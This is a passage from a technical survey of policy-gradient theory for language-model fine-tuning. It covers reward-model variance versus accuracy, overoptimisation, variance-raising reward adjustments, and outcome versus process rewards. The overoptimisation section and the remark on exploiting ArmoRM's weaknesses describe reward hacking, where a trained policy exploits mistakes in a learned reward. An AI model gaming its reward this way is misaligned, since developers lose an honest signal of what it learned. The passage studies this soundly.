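Both groups of policies start with the same average true reward, so the difference comes from which good response each policy already produces. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without considering the policy can't capture this. The example is extreme, though, because each reward model scores only one response as good. Two reward models that each gave partial credit to many good responses would differ less.

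### Experiments with trained reward models

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of good responses. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward because human judgements would have been expensive. They took prompts and response pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and relabelled the pairs with ArmoRM.

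They then trained five reward models that differed only in their data. The training pairs came from Pythia itself for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and from UltraFeedback for the rest. To get a sixth reward model with perfect accuracy but low variance, they multiplied ArmoRM's rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

Each reward model was normalised by its standard deviation over a sample of responses to 500 prompts. The total variance is then about 1, so the reward variance is roughly the fraction of the total that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which policy gradient can't use.

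| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia with RLOO, sampling two responses per prompt. A perfectly accurate reward model with low reward variance raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one epoch (half a pass through the prompts), reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in training reward and 0.83 with the increase in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with both increases. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the increase in true reward.

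These correlations rest on six reward models, and one of the six is an artificial model that combines the highest accuracy with the lowest variance. Including it makes accuracy look harmful, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. Their replications also found a much weaker connection with the true reward:

| Experiment | Variance and training reward | Variance and true reward | Variance plus accuracy and true reward |
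|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

In the last experiment, the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76, so variance could hardly explain the differences between them. Together, the experiments support a strong link between variance and the reward used for training. Variance alone is a weak predictor of the true reward, and the 0.83 figure is the most favourable of five.

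For the first couple of epochs, training on some of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. The gradient of the true reward points in the direction that raises it fastest per unit of movement, but a learned reward with a larger gradient can move the policy further in the same time. In this experiment, all five trained reward models had a higher variance than ArmoRM.

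The theory may not fully explain the experiments, because Razin and colleagues used the Adam optimiser. Adam rescales the gradient, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant changes little except their weight relative to the KL penalty. In preliminary tests, rescaling the rewards didn't change the pattern. Razin and colleagues suggest that rescaling also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradients. The shortage of useful differences between responses to the same prompt seems to matter more than the size of the rewards.

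### Four public reward models

A second set of experiments used reward models published by other developers. The best of the four on RewardBench, an accuracy benchmark, was GRM-Llama-3.2-3B with a score of 90.9, just ahead of GRM-Gemma-2-2B with 88.4. The other two did worse, with 74.5 for RM-Tulu-V2-8B and only 65.4 for RM-Gemma-2B. Razin and colleagues used each reward model to train six language models for two epochs. The table shows the rise in true reward, again measured by ArmoRM.

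| Language model | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

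RM-Gemma-2B is the clearest example of why reward variance alone is not enough to judge a reward model. It had the highest reward variance for all six language models and raised training reward the most for all six, but it never raised true reward the most. For example, training Pythia-2.8B against it raised training reward by 0.583 and true reward by 0.094. Training the same language model against GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised training reward by only 0.288, but true reward by 0.167. RM-Gemma-2B also had the lowest on-policy accuracy, between 0.64 and 0.68.

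The best reward model varied with the language model, as the theory allows, but the one with the top benchmark score was best for four of the six language models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the differences between reward models were within experimental error. RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its advantage on Llama-3.2-1B when Razin and colleagues replaced RLOO with GRPO. Benchmark accuracy therefore seems an imperfect but useful guide for choosing among ordinary reward models.

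All these experiments use ArmoRM's scores as the true reward, which limits what they can establish, because ArmoRM is itself a learned model that makes mistakes. If a response exploits a weakness that ArmoRM shares with the reward model used for training, both scores rise and the response counts as an improvement. The reward model could therefore disagree with people more than the experiments show. But simulating the true reward makes it possible to score thousands of responses consistently and to build a reward model with perfect accuracy, which human raters couldn't provide.

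### Overoptimisation

When Razin and colleagues trained for longer on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on it directly, and sometimes it fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking when the policy exploits specific mistakes in the reward model. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy tended to cause overoptimisation.

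Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), also using a reward model in place of people. They defined $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Under reinforcement learning, the true reward roughly followed $d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depended on the reward model. This curve rises to a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and then falls. It is an empirical fit, and the formula for tabular policies doesn't predict its shape. In the example with the exploit, the true reward stays almost flat for thousands of time units before it falls.

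Accuracy matters more as training goes on. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy, so less of their movement was wasted or harmful. In short runs, this advantage can matter less than the faster learning a high-variance reward model provides. Developers commonly train against a learned reward for only a few epochs, when speed matters most. Low variance also delays the harm from a bad reward model, so a slow start isn't evidence that the reward model is safe to train on for longer.

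### Which errors matter

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but the formula for the true reward suggests that some errors should do much more harm than others. Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on policy gradient for softmax-linear policies with one prompt.

A reward model's error is usually harmless if it gives a response a learned reward below the policy's starting average. The average learned reward never falls, so the response's advantage stays negative. The response can then gain probability only by sharing features with responses that training reinforces. Such an error is harmful on the best response, because training then suppresses the response it should reinforce.

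Errors on rare responses are also harmless for a while. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the learned and the true reward gives nearly the same policy up to time $T$ if the two rewards differ only on responses whose total probability at the start is small enough. But this threshold shrinks extremely fast as $T$ grows. With feature vectors of length 1 and rewards that differ by 1, the theorem guarantees that the two policies stay within 1% of each other (in total variation distance) up to time 5 only if the starting probability is at most $4\times10^{-24}$. The guarantee is very pessimistic, since an exploit that starts with 1% probability can take thousands of time units to matter, but it still can't justify ignoring rare errors in a long run.

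Giving a bad response a high learned reward can lead to reward hacking. Giving it a mediocre learned reward can also do harm, even if the best response still has the highest. If the bad response is common and its learned reward is above average, the policy can stall on it, just as it can on a response that really is mediocre. Underrating a mediocre response avoids that plateau, but it doesn't always help. If the mediocre response and the best one have very similar features, reinforcing the mediocre response also raises the probability of the best one, and the policy may need that increase to reach the best response at all.

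Shang and colleagues used part of this classification to define a new measure, harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't penalize a misranking if all the worse responses in the comparison score below the policy's average learned reward. To test it, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters using 13 reward models and again took ArmoRM as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to generate didn't help consistently, although the theory suggests it should. As of 2026, the theory explains why ordinary accuracy can mislead but hasn't produced a reliable replacement.

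The classification also applies to rewards from automatic checkers. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that added two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the requirements were about equally easy, both versions usually worked. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. If the model almost never meets both requirements at the start, the all-or-nothing reward has almost no variance, and partial credit may be the only way to start learning.

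### Methods that raise reward variance

If low reward variance slows training, raising it might help. Razin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training reward models to leave larger margins between better and worse responses, or combining several reward models so that they are less likely to all score a prompt's responses nearly equally.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, adjust the rewards after the reward model has scored a group of responses. Let the responses have probabilities $p_i$ and rewards $r_1\ge\dots\ge r_k$, all between $m$ and $M$. The method finds new rewards $z_i$ that maximise

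$$\sum_i p_i z_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i z_i=\sum_i p_i r_i,\quad z_1\ge z_2\ge\dots\ge z_k,\quad m\le z_i\le M.$$

The average stays fixed, so maximising the sum of squares maximises the variance. Maximising a convex function is hard in general, but here the maximum lies at a corner of the allowed region. Yang and colleagues show that at every corner the top responses get $M$, the bottom ones get $m$, and any in between share a single value. An algorithm can therefore check the corners quickly, and it spends most of its time sorting the rewards.

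For four equally likely responses with rewards 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method returns 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. The variance rises from 0.03 to 0.21. But the two best responses now have the same reward, so the method preserves the order only in the sense that it never reverses a pair. It also widens the gap between the second and third responses from 0.1 to 0.8. If the reward model was wrong about that close pair, the adjustment makes the error much more harmful.

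Yang and colleagues added the method to GRPO and report that training became significantly more efficient. The minimum-time theorem can't be the whole reason, because it sets only a lower limit and assumes a fixed reward function, whereas here a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any overall increase in scale:

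| Reward before adjustment | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO weight without adjustment | 1.39 | 0.28 | −0.28 | −1.39 |
| GRPO weight with adjustment | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.77 | −1.21 |

The weights are no larger overall, but the middle responses now count for much more and the best response for less. The method makes graded rewards nearly pass or fail. Yang and colleagues offer this as an indirect explanation of why GRPO works well with rule-based rewards of 0 and 1, which already have the highest possible variance for their average.

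## Token-by-token linear models with outcome and step rewards

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study autoregressive linear policies, which pick one token at a time using fixed features. They prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of reward queries needed. These bounds rest on strong assumptions and change greatly when process rewards are available.

### One correct response and a margin

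Suppose every response has $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $k$. The policy picks token $y_i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(w^\top\phi(x,y_{1:i}))$, where $w$ is a trainable vector shared across positions. Each feature vector $\phi(x,y_{1:i})$ has Euclidean norm at most 1. Each prompt $x$ has exactly one correct response $y^\star(x)$, which receives an outcome reward of 1, and every other response receives 0.

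The remaining assumption is a margin. For some vector $w^\star$ of length 1 and some $\gamma>0$, every prompt, position $i$ and wrong token $y$ must satisfy

$$w^{\star\top}\phi(x,y^\star_{1:i}) \;\ge\; w^{\star\top}\phi(x,y^\star_{1:i-1},y)+\gamma.$$

So $w^\star$ scores the correct next token at least $\gamma$ higher than any other token as long as all the earlier tokens are correct. The condition doesn't restrict the features after a mistake. Under the policy with $w=Rw^\star$, each wrong token is at most $e^{-R\gamma}$ times as likely as the correct one after a correct prefix. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens, responses of length 128 and $\gamma=0.1$, setting $R=130$ makes the whole response correct more than 99% of the time.

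These assumptions exclude two of the earlier obstacles. First, two prompts that push a shared feature in opposite directions can't both have a margin. Second, with a single correct response and no partial credit, no response earns an intermediate reward that the policy could stall on.

### Policy gradient as imitation of successes

At step $t$ the algorithm draws a prompt $x_t$ and a response $y_t$, obtains the reward $r_t$, and updates

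$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta_t\,r_t\,\nabla\log p_{w_t}(y_t\mid x_t).$$

The response comes from a behaviour policy $q_t$, which can differ from the policy being trained. A wrong response has reward 0 and leaves $w$ unchanged, while the correct response produces the same update as supervised training on that response. The algorithm therefore takes a gradient step on the loss $\ell_t(w)=-r_t\log p_w(y^\star\mid x_t)$. This loss is convex in $w$, although expected reward isn't concave.

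Taking one gradient step on each of a sequence of convex losses is called online gradient descent, and there is a standard way to bound its total loss. The proof compares $w_t$ with the fixed vector $v=Rw^\star$:

1. By convexity, each step moves $w_t$ closer to $v$ by an amount that grows with $\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(v)$, apart from an error proportional to the squared length of the step.
2. The gradient of $\ell_t$ is never longer than $2\ell_t$. With the learning rate $\eta_t=1/(4+2\|\nabla\log p_{w_t}(y_t\mid x_t)\|)$, no step is longer than ½, and the progress in step 1 outweighs the error.
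3. The distance to $v$ can't fall below zero, so the total loss is limited by $\|v\|^2$ and by the loss of $v$ itself. Choosing $R$ to be about $\log(NkT)/\gamma$ makes the second part negligible.
4. The reward is 1 with probability $q_t(y^\star\mid x_t)$, so averaging over the sampled responses brings in that factor.

For a prompt $x$ drawn at random, the result after $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[q_t(y^\star\mid x)\,\big(1-p_{w_t}(y^\star\mid x)\big)\big]\;\le\;\frac{40\,\log^2(NkT\gamma^2/2)}{\gamma^2}.$$

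The right-hand side hardly grows with $T$, so the policy can't keep failing on prompts where the behaviour policy often samples the correct response. If $q_t$ gives the correct response with probability at least $\alpha$ on every prompt, the average failure rate is at most the right-hand side divided by $\alpha T$.

With a constant learning rate, the bound is about $N$ times as large, because the rate has to be small enough for the longest gradients, and the gradient for a response of $N$ tokens can have length $2N$.

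The factor $40\log^2(\cdot)$ is about 11,000 for $k=32$, $N=128$, $\gamma=0.1$ and a million steps. The query counts below omit this factor, as the published statements do, so they show only how the number of queries scales.

### Prompts the base model can sometimes solve

Suppose the base model succeeds with probability $\alpha$. If the algorithm samples one response per prompt from an equal mixture of the base model and the uniform policy, it needs about $1/(\alpha\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ queries to reduce the failure rate to $\varepsilon$.

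Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu improve on this by spending more queries on prompts that the current policy gets wrong. The algorithm first samples a response from the current policy and, if it is correct, trains on it. Otherwise it draws up to $m\approx1/\alpha$ responses from the mixture and stops at the first correct one. Such a search succeeds at least 39% of the time. Since the policy can fail only about $1/\gamma^2$ times on solvable prompts, the expensive searches are limited in number, and the total is about

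$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

reward queries. For $\alpha=0.001$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.1$, this is 110,000, compared with 10 million for the simpler algorithm. A lower bound shows that any learner restricted to one query per prompt needs the larger number in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. RLOO and GRPO, by contrast, normally draw a fixed number of responses per prompt, whether or not one succeeds.

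### The likelihood quantile

A real base model has a different success probability on each prompt. To describe a whole set of prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile of a policy $q$ as

$$\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon)=\sup\big\{\alpha:\Pr_x\big(q(y^\star(x)\mid x)\le\alpha\big)\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

The likelihood quantile $\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon)$ is the lowest success probability among the prompts that remain after removing the worst fraction $\varepsilon$. If a model solves half the prompts 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, then $\mathcal Q_q(0.4)=0.001$ and $\mathcal Q_q(0.5)=0.5$.

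Unlike the quantile, response coverage $C$ always accounts for the hardest prompts, because it averages $1/q(y^\star\mid x)$ over all prompts. By Markov's inequality, $\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon)\ge\varepsilon/C$, so a small $C$ guarantees a reasonable quantile. But a reasonable quantile doesn't guarantee a small $C$. Suppose the vocabulary has 32 tokens and responses have length 128, and a model solves each of 99% of prompts with probability 0.5 and guesses uniformly on the rest. Then $C$ is above $10^{190}$, even though $\mathcal Q_q(0.02)$ is 0.5.

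For an average failure rate of $\varepsilon$ over all prompts, the bound has the same form as before, with $\alpha$ replaced by roughly $\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon)$. In the last example, reaching 2% failure takes few queries, but reaching 0.5% requires learning some of the prompts on which the model guesses, and each of those may take $k^N$ queries.

No algorithm can avoid the factor of $k^N$ in general. Suppose $M$ prompts have no features in common and each has an arbitrary correct response. A vector that fits them all needs a separate component for each of the $N$ response tokens of each prompt, so the margin is $1/\sqrt{MN}$. Learning about one prompt doesn't help with the others, and a failed query eliminates only one of that prompt's $k^N$ possible responses. The lower bound for outcome rewards uses essentially this construction. The bound is about $k^N/(N\gamma^2)$ queries, within a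 factor of $N$ of the upper bound, ignoring logarithms.

Better pre-training can't always remove this difficulty. With fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, every pre-training algorithm has some problem on which $\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon)$ is at most $k^{-N}$. With more examples than that, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with an adaptive learning rate already brings the base model's failure rate down to about $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, outcome rewards therefore can't bring the policy's error far below the base model's without exponentially many queries, a limit Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the base model barrier.

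The two halves of this argument use different worst cases. In the worst case for pre-training, the correct response is either all 1s or all 2s, so a learner that tried only those two responses could solve each prompt with two queries. The example with unrelated prompts makes both pre-training and post-training hard, but only up to about $1/(N\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples.

### Rewards for correct prefixes

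Suppose a process reward returns 1 for every partial response whose tokens so far are all correct. The update trains on each token that receives a reward of 1. When the current policy gets a prompt wrong, the algorithm builds a correct response from left to right, drawing tokens at each position from the mixture of the base model and the uniform policy until one receives a reward of 1.

The algorithm thus replaces one search among $k^N$ responses with $N$ searches among $k$ tokens. The table shows the expected number of draws from the base model needed to find one correct 128-token response with a vocabulary of 32 tokens.

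| Chance of the correct next token | Whole responses, with outcome rewards | Single tokens, with process rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 (uniform guessing) | $32^{128}\approx4.6\times10^{192}$ | $128\times32=4{,}096$ |
| 50% | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | 256 |
| 95% | 710 | 135 |

The number of queries now depends on a token-level likelihood quantile, which is defined like the ordinary one but uses the lowest probability the policy gives to any correct next token. With vocabulary size $k$, the total is at most about $(Nk+1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$. The theorem allows extra tries so that all 128 searches are likely to succeed, which raises the limit for one response from 4,096 to 48,000.

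A good base model still helps. If the features have additional symmetry, about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples reduce the number of queries process-reward training needs to $(N+1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$, removing the factor $k$. But Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu acknowledge that combining the two doesn't beat SGD with an adaptive learning rate, which would reach the same error from those labelled examples alone.

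Access to this process reward is close to having the answers, because anyone who can query it can recover the full correct response in a few thousand tries and then do ordinary supervised training. Real problems usually have many correct solutions, and a checker that accepts any sound step doesn't identify a unique next token.

### Fully on-policy updates

The algorithm behind these bounds differs from the one developers use. Half of its exploratory samples come from the uniform policy, which would produce gibberish for a real language model. It uses the base model only as a source of samples, and $w$ can start at zero. It also omits the importance weight $p_{w_t}(y_t\mid x_t)/q_t(y_t\mid x_t)$ that would make the update an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient.

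Restoring the weight but clipping it between $1/\zeta$ and $\zeta$ multiplies the bounds by $\zeta^2$, which is 1.44 for $\zeta=1.2$. This result doesn't cover PPO exactly, because PPO clips differently, token by token.

If every response comes from the current policy, the weight is always 1 and the update is true policy gradient. The guarantee is then much weaker, because the policy's success probability on a prompt can fall while it learns others. Let $\bar q_0$ be the base model's average success probability. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, with a small enough constant learning rate, a policy picked at random from the training run succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on at least a fraction $\bar q_0-\delta$ of prompts, on average over training runs. The number of updates is about

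$$\frac{N}{\gamma^4\delta^2\varepsilon}\,\max\Big(1,\frac{1-\bar q_0}{\delta}\Big).$$

The proof first shows that small steps on a smooth objective can't lower the average success probability much, so it stays near $\bar q_0$ or above. Setting $q_t=p_{w_t}$ in the argument about convex losses then shows that $p(1-p)$ becomes small on average, where $p$ is the success probability on a prompt. Most prompts must therefore have $p$ near 0 or 1, and the fraction near 1 is roughly the average success probability.

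For a base model that succeeds 60% of the time on average, with $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem guarantees at least 90% success on 55% of prompts. This guarantees an average of only 49.5%, which is below the starting average. The theorem therefore shows that training makes the policy more consistent on each prompt, but not that it raises average accuracy. For $N=128$ and $\gamma=0.1$, it requires around $4\times10^{10}$ updates, while the search-based algorithm needs around 1,000 for the same $\varepsilon$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu expect that a better proof would reduce the gap. For softmax-linear policies with other rewards, Huang and colleagues show that on-policy training can be exponentially slow even when the base model has good coverage.

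### Experiments

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested on-policy training on a synthetic task with 32 tokens and responses of length 128. The prompts formed 32 clusters, and each correct token depended on the prompt and the token before it. After supervised pre-training, the base model gave the correct response with probability below $10^{-12}$ at the centres of four clusters. They describe these four clusters as outside the base model's support.

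With outcome rewards, the success probability on all four stayed near zero and the test error stopped improving. With process rewards, the average success probability over the four rose and the test error kept falling. A response can have probability $10^{-12}$ even if the model gives each correct token a probability of 81%, so the model may have already learned most of what it needed. Process rewards also let training progress from left to right, because the policy can learn the first tokens from responses that go wrong later.

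The failure with outcome rewards is unsurprising. Training used about 4.1 million responses, of which roughly 500,000 were for these four clusters. At the starting probabilities, the expected number of successes among those 500,000 was less than one millionth, so only transfer from the other clusters could have helped. Some transfer was possible because all clusters share the features for pairs of neighbouring tokens, but it wasn't enough.

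Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared two released models, Qwen3-8B-Base and its post-trained version Qwen3-8B, on the 500 problems in Math-500, estimating each success probability from 64 responses. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile over most of the range, but for small enough $\varepsilon$ the estimated quantile was zero for both models. They interpret this as a sign that post-training didn't extend the model's support.

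I think this is weak evidence for the barrier. A model that succeeds 4% of the time fails on all 64 attempts about 7% of the time, so an estimate of zero doesn't mean success is exponentially rare. The sampling settings also excluded unlikely tokens, which can make a rare correct response impossible. Finally, the comparison uses finished models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards from the rest of post-training.

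### When outcome rewards are enough

Results for outcome rewards are much more favourable under other assumptions. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study softmax-linear policies with a KL penalty and count reward queries separately from samples drawn from the model. Their assumptions make differences in reward linear in $d$ features, so the reward for one response gives information about others, whereas in the setting with a single correct response, a failure rules out only the response that was tried.

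Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses from the base model but queries the reward only if the difference between a pair's features points in a direction that earlier pairs haven't covered. With $d$ features, there can't be many such pairs. The algorithm then fits a linear reward, uses it to collect more data, and generates responses by sampling from the base model and accepting each sample with a probability that grows with its fitted reward. The number of reward queries is polynomial in $d$, $1/\lambda$ and $1/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on how well the base model covers good responses.

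The number of samples an algorithm needs does depend on coverage, which Foster and colleagues measure by the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, of a response's probability under the best penalised policy to its probability under the base model. They prove that, with enough features, every algorithm in their framework must in the worst case either draw a number of samples proportional to this ratio, up to a limit set by the KL penalty, or query the reward for a constant fraction of all responses. An algorithm therefore needs good coverage to run fast, but not to use little reward data.

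The KL penalty keeps the ratio from reaching $k^N$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most $e^{1/\lambda}$, or about $5\times10^8$ for $\lambda=0.05$. But the penalty does this by making the goal easier. If the only correct response has probability $10^{-12}$ under the base model, the best penalised policy still produces it only about 0.05% of the time.

Foster and colleagues also prove a limit on algorithms, including on-policy policy gradient, that query rewards only for responses drawn from softmax-linear policies in the given class. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no such algorithm can keep both its number of reward queries and its running time polynomial on every problem, even if the running time may grow polynomially in $e^{1/\lambda}$. SpannerSampling avoids this limit because its rejection sampling produces distributions outside the class.

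The last algorithm achieves token-level coverage without process rewards. It learns from the final token backwards, using complete responses that continue from chosen prefixes. The number of samples it needs depends on the largest ratio for any single token. This can be 2 when the ratio for whole responses of $N$ tokens is $2^N$, which is $3.4\times10^{38}$ for 128 tokens.

The condition is that the best penalised policy must be an autoregressive linear policy. Rewards that are linear in token features don't guarantee this. The condition must also hold after wrong prefixes, on which Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu place no restriction. Suppose one arbitrary response out of $k^N$ is correct and the penalty is weak enough for the best policy to favour it. The condition can't hold for every such problem with few features and moderate weights, because the algorithm would then find the correct response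 in polynomially many guesses, which is impossible.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare the two kinds of reward on a fixed dataset. They take complete attempts labelled only with a total reward and fit a reward for each step, so that the fitted steps add up to the observed totals. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated expected reward is at most of order

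$$N^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{step}}\log|\mathcal R|}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and $C_{\mathrm{step}}$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ and the data take a given action in a given state.

The proof limits how much errors in individual steps can cancel in the total, and so go unnoticed, in states that the data visit often. Given such a state, the steps before it are independent of the steps after it, so if the error in either part varied a lot, the error in the total would too. A good fit to the totals rules that out. Outcome labels are therefore about as informative as step labels, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

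The result is useful when many routes lead to the same state, as in robotics. In token-by-token generation, different routes never lead to the same state, and Jia and colleagues note that $C_{\mathrm{step}}$ then becomes a ratio for whole responses, so the exponential saving disappears. Their result also concerns the data needed to fit a reward, while Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count every query made while searching for a correct response, including queries to a learned reward model. The two can differ because a learner that can score every response may still be unable to find one that scores well.

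So outcome rewards are enough when the problem has structure that lets the learner apply information from one response to another. If the problem lacks that structure and the base model almost never succeeds, the learner needs feedback on partial responses.

### Errors in a learned process reward

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume exact process rewards and leave open how to learn them. A simple calculation shows how sensitive the left-to-right search is. Suppose the checker always accepts a correct token but also accepts a wrong one with probability $e$ each time. If a draw is correct with probability $a$, the search passes a position correctly with probability $a/(a+(1-a)e)$, with no limit on tries. For 128 positions and 32 tokens, the chance of a fully correct response is:

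| Wrong tokens accepted | Base model guesses uniformly | Base model picks the correct token 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 67% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 70% |
| 1% | about $10^{-15}$ | 3% |

The better base model makes the search more robust because it proposes fewer wrong tokens. If an exact outcome check is available, the learner can discard failures and repeat the search. At an error rate of 0.1%, this takes about 50 searches per correct response even with uniform guessing, but at 1% it takes about $10^{15}$, and the number of searches is exponential again. For a weak base model, the error rate has to be around $1/(Nk)$ or lower.

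Without an outcome check, the policy trains on the wrong tokens. The proof needs $Rw^\star$ to have almost no loss, but this no longer holds, because $Rw^\star$ gives very little probability to a wrong token after a correct prefix. If an average update rewards $\rho$ wrong tokens, the same argument leaves an error term of order $\rho/\gamma$, up to logarithms, which longer training doesn't remove. If the checker instead always rejects one of the correct tokens, the search can't get past that position, and the policy learns nothing about the rest of the response from that prompt.

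Jia and colleagues prove a general bound for process rewards learned from outcomes. As the reward for each step, they use its advantage under some policy $\mu$. The advantages along a response add up to its true reward minus a constant, so maximising them gives the same best policy as the true reward. If the learned advantages have mean squared error $\epsilon_{\mathrm{fit}}$ on the data, and the trained policy is within $\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ of the best under the learned reward, its true shortfall is at most

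$$2N\sqrt{C\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{fit}}}+\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

Here $C$ measures how well the data cover whatever any policy might do. Even if $C$ were 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 over 128 steps would require a typical error below 0.0004 per step. For token-by-token generation, $C$ is at least $k^N$, because for every response some policy always gives it. The bound then guarantees nothing unless the learned advantages are essentially exact.

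Using $\mu$'s Q-function, its expected final reward after each step, as the step reward can fail even without estimation error. Suppose a response has two steps. One first step leads to a final reward of 0.8 whatever follows. Another leads to 1 with the best second step, but $\mu$ averages only 0.1 from there. Adding the Q-values over both steps gives 1.6 for the first route and 1.1 for the second, so training would favour the worse route. Advantages subtract $\mu$'s expected final reward before each step, so their sums rank the two routes correctly.

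Developers can estimate advantages by having $\mu$ complete a partial response many times and recording how often it succeeds. This only works if some attempts succeed. If $\mu$ picks each correct token half the time, a correct prefix 10 tokens from the end leads to success about once in 1,000 attempts. After the first token of a 128-token response, the rate is about one in $10^{38}$, so the estimates for a correct and a wrong first token will both be zero.

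## Transformers and other neural policies

The lower bound from reward variance applies to every autoregressive policy, but guarantees that policy gradient will succeed don't yet. For neural networks, researchers have proved such guarantees by limiting how much of the network changes, or by assuming that the objective has no bad stationary points.

### Very wide networks

*Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that a variant of PPO converges to the best policy if the policy and the critic (the network that estimates future reward) are wide enough. *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves the same for natural policy gradient with two-layer networks. It also proves that plain policy gradient converges to a stationary point, and that all stationary points are globally optimal under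 further conditions on what the networks can represent.

Width helps because a wide network can change its output a lot while each neuron hardly moves. Take a two-layer network with $m$ neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\max(0,\,w_j^\top x).$$

If training moves the weights of a network with $m$ neurons by a total distance $R$, a typical neuron moves by only $R/\sqrt m$. These small changes can add up to a change of about $R$ in the output, but only a fraction of roughly $R/\sqrt m$ of the neurons switch on or off for a given input. With a million neurons and $R=10$, that is about 1%, so the network is almost linear in its weights. Proofs of this kind usually keep the network in this regime by confining the weights to a ball around their starting values.

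The resulting policy is close to a softmax-linear policy with a huge number of random features, so these theorems cover neural networks but not feature learning. Another limitation is that a base model's features come from pretraining rather than from random initial weights.

### Learning the reward model as well

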